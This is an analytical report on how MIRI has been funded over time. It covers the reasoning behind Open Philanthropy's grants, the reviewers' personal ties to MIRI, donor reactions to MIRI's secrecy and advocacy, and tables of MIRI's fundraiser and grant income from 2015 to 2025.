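MIRI's fundraiser was then well behind those of earlier years. Soares worried that donors expected Open Philanthropy to take over funding MIRI, or thought Open Philanthropy wanted them to give less. Lewis suspected that the criticism had discouraged them, though he acknowledged that they might be waiting to see what others gave. The totals can't be used to distinguish between these explanations, because a large grant and a critical review had arrived together.

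### Why staff still suggested MIRI

That winter, Dewey and Nick Beckstead included MIRI in Open Philanthropy's list of staff suggestions for individual donors. Both had helped decide the grant, and Beckstead had led the investigation. They could suggest MIRI without contradicting the review because the list covered only charities whose funding gap Open Philanthropy had chosen not to fill. MIRI still had a gap because of Open Philanthropy's reservations. A place on the list did not mean that staff rated MIRI above charities that Open Philanthropy had fully funded.

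The list described its entries as "reasonably strong options" rather than outright recommendations. Dewey repeated the reservations from the review and told donors not to treat Open Philanthropy's funding as decisive evidence. He still saw MIRI as the organisation most fully focused on catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Because he was so uncertain, he wanted individual donors to judge for themselves.

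Beckstead first advised donors to give where they had already decided to, let a better-informed person choose, or enter a donor lottery, in which participants pool their money and the winner decides where it goes. He next recommended MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the Centre for Effective Altruism and the careers group 80,000 Hours. For AI risk, he preferred MIRI to FHI because he thought MIRI had a larger funding gap. He disclosed that he had worked at FHI and said he tended to favour larger grants in this area than his colleagues did.

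Open Philanthropy's 2015 suggestions did not include MIRI or any other AI group. MIRI's appearance a year later reflects the list's expansion to AI as much as any change in MIRI.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher in Oxford, donated to MIRI for the first time that year. He did not fully endorse its work and was not convinced by its research plans or anyone else's. The biggest change was in the field, where more researchers were starting to work on AI safety with mainstream methods. He thought those projects were short of people more than money, whereas MIRI had candidates to hire and had just missed its fundraising target. He guessed that this made money 5 to 20 times more useful at MIRI, relative to people's time, than at other technical AI safety projects.

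Cotton-Barratt called the graduate student comparison "bemusingly unfair", because putting a vague problem into mathematical terms can be harder than solving it afterwards. He also rejected the kind of pressure Karnofsky had recommended in 2012. He thought withholding money was an uncooperative way to change a charity's direction, and preferred to give and tell MIRI his concerns. Muehlhauser, who had moved to Open Philanthropy but taken no part in the grant decision, commented that he had donated too, for similar reasons.

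### The 2017 reassessment

Open Philanthropy had planned to look at MIRI in depth again after two years, but after only one, in October 2017, it committed $3.75M over three years. It said the main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by one machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation in the field, who also cared about AI safety. The researcher was far more excited about MIRI's technical work than anyone comparable Open Philanthropy had found before. Open Philanthropy had also made more AI safety grants by then, so a large one to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement.

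Lewis conceded the bet, and Shulman sent the $1,000 to MIRI. But the result is weaker evidence for the research than it sounds. Open Philanthropy remained sceptical overall after hearing its advisers' opinions, and had become more confident only that the work had a real chance of proving extremely valuable. A funder that keeps consulting experts about an unusual project is also increasingly likely to find an enthusiast, even if the average opinion stays the same.

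MIRI's standing in Open Philanthropy's staff suggestions hardly changed in 2017. Dewey wrote a short entry on MIRI and referred readers to earlier write-ups. He was putting his own long-term giving into a fund that Beckstead managed. Beckstead now ranked MIRI level with FHI because their funding gaps looked more alike. He had also become more impressed with both groups' track records, including their ability to attract talented people.

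Donors could learn less from later grants. MIRI (2019) reported that Open Philanthropy set the 2019 award by averaging separate judgments from a committee of staff and trusted outside advisers. Open Philanthropy set the 2020 amount the same way, and said its view of the basic pros and cons was largely unchanged. Donors could see that the grant had grown, but not which new evidence, if any, had persuaded the committee.

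### The reviewers' ties to MIRI

Ben Hoskin, who compares AI safety charities every year under the name Larks, wrote in 2016 that the disclosures in Open Philanthropy's review were "painful to read". He said analysts would not normally live with the people they assess, or date their coworkers. Christiano had also written papers with MIRI researchers, and Open Philanthropy left older work out of its review partly to avoid this conflict of interest.

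Friendship does not explain the 2016 verdict, since Dewey knew MIRI well and remained unconvinced, and the anonymous academics were mostly unimpressed too. Personal ties matter more for the favourable opinions, because friendship could make reviewers too generous. Christiano may have been relatively optimistic because he understood the problem more deeply, as Open Philanthropy suggested, or because he had helped with some of MIRI's research. Cotton-Barratt disclosed that he knew several MIRI staff personally, and his trust in ideas they had not yet managed to explain came partly from talking with them. If only people who have talked with MIRI for years can appreciate its work, as Soares came close to saying, the reviewers best able to judge it will usually be the least independent.

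Expert reviewers could tell a donor whether a proof was correct, how hard it was and whether others would build on it. They could only forecast whether the proof would lower the risk from an AI that did not yet exist, and they disagreed widely.

### Hoskin's comparisons and the secrecy policy

Hoskin's reviews were meant for donors comparing MIRI with its rivals. He read each group's research from that year and weighed it against the money the group had spent, which he admitted was a subjective judgment. MIRI listed his 2016 assessment among its endorsements. A year later Larks called MIRI a "long-shot bet" on its own view of how AI would develop, but "basically irreplaceable" if that view was right. He found no paper from that year as important as the best of the year before.

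Hoskin's method depended on published research. In 2018 MIRI stopped publishing most of its results by default, out of concern that some could help others build dangerous AI sooner. Hoskin answered that donors cannot fund people just because they say they are doing good work, since anyone could abuse that trust. He thought MIRI might have important secrets, but it might equally have produced nothing worth publishing, or have come to enjoy believing that it had secrets. He argued that the researchers' intelligence was not enough to show that their work was valuable, because talented groups have spent years in isolation on pointless work. He decided he could not donate in good faith without more disclosure.

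Hoskin was judging what donors could know, and he did not claim that the research had got worse. His judgment reached well beyond his regular readers. Slate Star Codex's *A Maximally Lazy Guide To Giving To Charity In 2019* (2019) sent people interested in AI safety to his latest comparison and told those in a hurry to search for the conclusions.

Raising for Effective Giving formally recommended MIRI. Its advice is linked unusually clearly to fundraiser money in 2017, when poker players matched donations to MIRI, although the players might have chosen MIRI anyway.

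### The 2025 debate

By 2025 MIRI had turned to public advocacy, so the old reviews of its mathematics were of little use to new donors. Readers on the EA Forum asked to see outputs and budgets instead. A MIRI employee replied that the organization was seeking only donors who accept bets whose results are hard to measure.

In 2012 Muehlhauser agreed with Karnofsky that the institute should test itself against quick, clear results wherever it could, but warned that long-range research produces few of them. The 2025 reply put more of the burden on donors. It fairly describes the risk they take, since nobody can measure how much a book or a briefing lowers the chance of extinction. But a charity can list what it produced and what each part cost, which is much of what the readers had asked for.

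## MIRI's share of effective altruist giving

MIRI's share of effective altruist giving can mean either the share of MIRI's income that came from donors to its fundraisers or the share of all longtermist giving (gifts meant to improve the long-run future) that went to MIRI. MIRI's accounts provide a fairly good measure of the first. There is no continuous data series for the second, and the few years with usable figures count different things.

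### From fundraisers to large gifts

In 2015 MIRI took in about $1.6M. Two fundraisers brought in $960,000 of that, about three-fifths. Gifts at other times added $467,000, and grants added $167,000.

The table compares each year's fundraisers with all the gifts and grants that MIRI reported on Form 990, the return that US charities file with the IRS. The totals leave out investment income and come from ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, which collects these returns. MIRI's latest return there is for 2024, so the 2025 row uses its audited accounts.

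| Year | Gifts and grants | From fundraisers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $1,584,114 | $960,000 | 61% |
| 2016 | $2,277,661 | $589,248 | 26% |
| 2017 | $5,846,451 | $2,504,625 | 43% |
| 2018 | $5,518,515 | $951,817 | 17% |
| 2019 | $4,548,281 | $601,120 | 13% |
| 2020 | $7,629,217 | no fundraiser | 0% |
| 2021 | $25,771,321 | no fundraiser | 0% |
| 2022 | $1,598,557 | no fundraiser | 0% |
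| 2023 | $1,200,992 | no fundraiser | 0% |
| 2024 | $595,907 | no fundraiser | 0% |
| 2025 | $2,289,956 | up to $1,802,437, without the match | up to 79% |

Over the ten years to 2024, MIRI's fundraisers brought in $5.6M of $56.6M, or 10%. This share slightly overstates what ordinary donors gave, because the fundraiser totals include matching money and, in 2017, a $100,000 grant. Some December gifts may also belong in the next year's accounts.

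The 2025 share is an upper bound. MIRI's *Independent Auditors Report for 2025* lists $1,471,502 in contributions and $818,454 in grants. Neither figure is large enough to include SFF's $1.6M match, so MIRI probably recorded the match in 2026, after SFF had checked the receipts. The contributions are also smaller than the $1.8M that MIRI credits to fundraiser donors. Some of the donors' money may have been recorded as grants, for instance if it came through donor-advised funds, and some may have been recorded in the 2026 accounts.

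The public returns leave out donors' names, but MIRI has published enough to identify much of the rest. MIRI counted 745 contributors in 2017, 38% more than in 2016 and about twice the number who gave to that year's fundraiser. Open Philanthropy paid it $1.25M, and an anonymous donor gave $1.01M in ether in May 2017. In 2016 MIRI expected future fundraisers to supply about four-fifths of its donations, not counting grants. Their share in 2017 was lower, about 55%, largely because of the anonymous gift.

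Open Philanthropy's share of the total was fairly steady at first. Its $500,000 grant in 2016 equalled 22% of MIRI's gifts and grants that year, and its 2017 payment equalled 21%. Longterm Wiki's *MIRI (Machine Intelligence Research Institute)*, a secondary compilation that cites Open Philanthropy, puts the funder's support at $1.4M in 2018 and $2.31M in 2019, or 25% and 51% of the totals in the table. The wiki's figure of about 60% for 2020 and 2021 is a share of MIRI's predicted budgets, so it isn't comparable with the earlier percentages. Open Philanthropy's share of what MIRI actually received in 2021 was much lower, because two gifts from other donors in May made up 77% of the year's $25.8M.

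MIRI booked the larger of those gifts in full in 2021, but it could not spend the last $5,592,829 until 2025, according to MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021). MIRI spent $7.7M in 2025, so that amount could have paid for 73% of the year's costs. Form 990 income is therefore a poor guide to who was paying for MIRI's work in any year after 2021.

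MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists twelve donors who have each given at least $500,000. Nine are individuals, including Buterin and three anonymous Ethereum investors. Much of the growth in large gifts came from people who had become rich from a cryptocurrency's rising price, and MIRI could not expect them to give every year.

### What the institutions gave

Open Philanthropy's four main awards to MIRI between 2016 and 2020 total $14.6M, and it added money to the 2019 award in November of that year. According to the EA Forum, by July 2022 MIRI had received over $14.7M from Open Philanthropy, nearly $900,000 from SFF and over $670,000 from EA Funds. EA Funds includes the Long-Term Future Fund, which distributes money from other donors, so what looks like an institutional grant to MIRI can include small donors' money.

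MIRI's list of top contributors, updated in April 2026, gives higher lifetime totals:

| Funder | By July 2022 | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | over $14.7M | $15,925,143 |
| SFF | nearly $900,000 | $3,372,000 |
| EA Funds / Long-Term Future Fund | over $670,000 | $788,994 |

The columns are not strictly comparable, because MIRI credits donors with the matching money their gifts attracted. That could account for some or all of Open Philanthropy's increase. SFF's increase of about $2.5M is too large to explain this way, and $1.6M of it is probably the 2025 match. SFF has been a more important source of funding than the Long-Term Future Fund in recent years.

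Some institutional money also passes through MIRI to projects with separate budgets. Donors restricted $310,000 of the $422,338 in grants for 2024, according to MIRI's *Independent Auditors Report for 2024* (2025). At the end of that year, MIRI held $166,395 for AI Impacts, a forecasting project. A grant database that lists every award to MIRI will therefore overstate support for MIRI's own work.

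### The latest gifts

The 2025 fundraiser, its match and the two large gifts that followed came to $16,302,437. Fundraiser donors gave $1,802,437 of this, or 11%. Moskovitz gave 61%, the anonymous donor 18% and SFF 10%.

The fundraiser donors' share rises to 29% if the total leaves out Moskovitz's $10M, which was separate from the fundraiser's goal. If they are credited with the match, which depended on their gifts, their share of the full $16.3M is 21%. None of these figures is a share of a year's income, because the gifts span two calendar years and MIRI received other money in both.

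Moskovitz is an individual, and the anonymous donor appears to be one of the Ethereum investors on MIRI's list. If so, individuals supplied about 90% of the $16.3M. The change since 2015 is therefore more a move from a few hundred people to a handful than from individuals to institutions.

### How much of the movement's money went to MIRI

The EA Survey asks people in the movement how much they gave and to which organizations. *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists* found that MIRI was the fourth-largest destination for respondents' donations in 2013. The three ahead of it were GiveWell's top picks: the Against Malaria Foundation, the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative and GiveDirectly. Unrestricted gifts to GiveWell came fifth.

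Respondents reported donating $5.23M in total. If the ranking is by money, MIRI received at most a quarter of that, or $1.3M, because three other charities each received at least as much. It probably received much less. Still, its high rank in a movement that then gave mostly to global poverty suggests that MIRI had a loyal following.

That rank is the only figure found for MIRI in these surveys. The overall results for later years show why a trend would be hard to read even with more:

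| Year of gifts | People reporting | Total | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | not given | $5.23M | $450 |
| 2015 | about 1,000 | $6.6M | $250 |
| 2016 | about 1,000 | $9.8M | $655 |
| 2017 | 1,891 | much higher than 2016 | slightly higher than 2016 |
| 2018 | 1,704 | about $16M | $684 |
| 2019 | 1,423 | about $10.7M | $528 |

Nobody ran the survey in 2016, so the 2017 survey asked about donations in both 2015 and 2016. Huw Thomas, who wrote up the donation results, thought the median donation rose between those years partly because respondents had become more involved in the movement. Between the two years, 150 people started giving and 29 stopped. Because the survey covered people as they were becoming involved, we can infer little from the rise about whether the movement as a whole gave more.

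The totals are even less stable, because a few people give most of the money. Rethink Priorities, the research group that runs the survey, found that 1.3% of donors gave 57% of the money reported for 2018. In 2019 the same fraction, fewer than twenty people, gave 60%. A single gift the size of Buterin's to MIRI in 2017 would have been nearly 5% of the total reported for 2018. MIRI's apparent share can therefore depend more on whether one such donor takes the survey than on the choices of hundreds of others.

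Dividing MIRI's fundraiser totals by the survey totals would not give MIRI's share of effective altruist giving, because many fundraiser donors did not take the survey and some may not consider themselves effective altruists.

Open Philanthropy's grants allow a cleaner comparison, though only for one funder. Karnofsky reported about $11M in grants for reducing risks from advanced AI in *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017*. MIRI's $500,000 was 4.5% of that, and about 0.5% of the more than $100M that Open Philanthropy recommended across all causes. Open Philanthropy recommended $5.56M to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, eleven times what MIRI got. It also recommended $2.4M for a machine learning institute in Montreal and about $2M for FHI.

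For the longer period, Longterm Wiki's *Longtermist Funders* puts Open Philanthropy's total AI safety funding at $336M. MIRI's $14.7M is 4.4% of this, almost the same share as in 2016. The similarity is misleading because MIRI's known awards stop in 2020, while the $336M includes later grants to other groups. MIRI's share up to 2020 must therefore have been above 4.4%, and MIRI has since received little or nothing in new Open Philanthropy grants. The wiki is a secondary source, so the percentage is approximate.

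According to the same wiki, Open Philanthropy accounts for about 60% of external funding for AI safety. It is unclear which years and donors that figure covers, so it cannot be used to calculate MIRI's share. Grant databases also omit most small gifts, so they understate MIRI's support among ordinary donors. They would miss nearly all of the roughly 540 contributors it had in 2016.

### Why the shares changed

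Large gifts explain most of the fall in the fundraisers' share before 2020. Between 2015 and 2019, money from outside the fundraisers grew from about $620,000 to $3.9M. If fundraisers had brought in $960,000 in 2019, as they had in 2015, their share would still have fallen from 61% to about 20%. The drop in fundraiser money accounts for the rest of the fall, to 13%.

Large funders might also have discouraged smaller ones, as Soares feared in 2016. The number of contributors rose by 38% in 2017, when Open Philanthropy more than doubled its payment, which is evidence against a strong effect. But cryptocurrency was also booming that year, and giving by donors who felt richer may have hidden the effect.

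The growth of the field matters more for MIRI's share of longtermist giving. In the movement's early years, donors worried about AI had few groups to choose from, but by 2016 Open Philanthropy was supporting several others. MIRI's share could therefore shrink even if its income grew every year. It is unknown how many small donors moved to the newer groups, because MIRI's accounts don't show whether a donor who left gave elsewhere or stopped giving.

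MIRI's decision to keep most of its research private came too late to explain the first large fall in the fundraisers' share, from 61% to 26%. MIRI began adopting the policy in early 2017, after that fall, and then had its best fundraiser up to that time. It did not fully explain the policy until 2018. It may have lost some donors in 2019 because of the policy, as MIRI itself suspected, but Open Philanthropy gave more in 2019 and 2020.

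For the years after 2020, the audited accounts separate grants from other contributions. MIRI's *Independent Auditors Report for 2023* (2024) covers the first two years:

| Year | Grants | Other contributions | Spent on fundraising | Spent on research | Spent on outreach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $936,227 | $662,330 | $134,589 | $3.6M | $0.2M |
| 2023 | $922,000 | $278,992 | $158,442 | $5.1M | $0.9M |
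| 2024 | $422,338 | $173,568 | $22,430 | $3.2M | $1.8M |
| 2025 | $818,454 | $1,471,502 | $86,223 | $1.8M | $3.8M |

Other contributions fell by three-quarters in two years. By 2024 they would have covered less than 3% of MIRI's $6.5M spending. MIRI had plenty of money from 2021 and was hardly asking for more, so the fall does not necessarily mean its donors had lost interest.

The 2025 fundraiser suggests that many past donors still supported MIRI. Returning donors gave about $1.1M, or 62% of what donors gave in total. That is more than six times the 2024 contributions line. The match and the tax deadline helped, and "returning" may include people who had last given many years earlier. Still, this is good evidence that small gifts had been low more because MIRI paused its fundraising than because it lost support.

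The turn to public advocacy is harder to assess because it overlaps with the pause. Outreach rose from 5% of MIRI's programme spending in 2022 to 35% in 2024, while contributions fell. It then reached 68% in 2025, when contributions rose more than eightfold. These percentages understate the change, because MIRI's research was also largely about policy by 2024. MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025) describes that year's research programme as work on AI governance, including how to verify international agreements.

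Some of MIRI's new donors in 2025 may have come through its book or publicity, but MIRI has not said how they heard of it. It spent $350,000 on advertising that year, up from $250 the year before, and earned $378,000 from book sales and royalties.

The accounts also do not show how many former donors did not give again because they preferred the old research. Open Philanthropy's known grants ended before MIRI turned to advocacy, so the advocacy did not cause them to stop, though it may have discouraged later ones. Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, still gave to MIRI directly in 2026.
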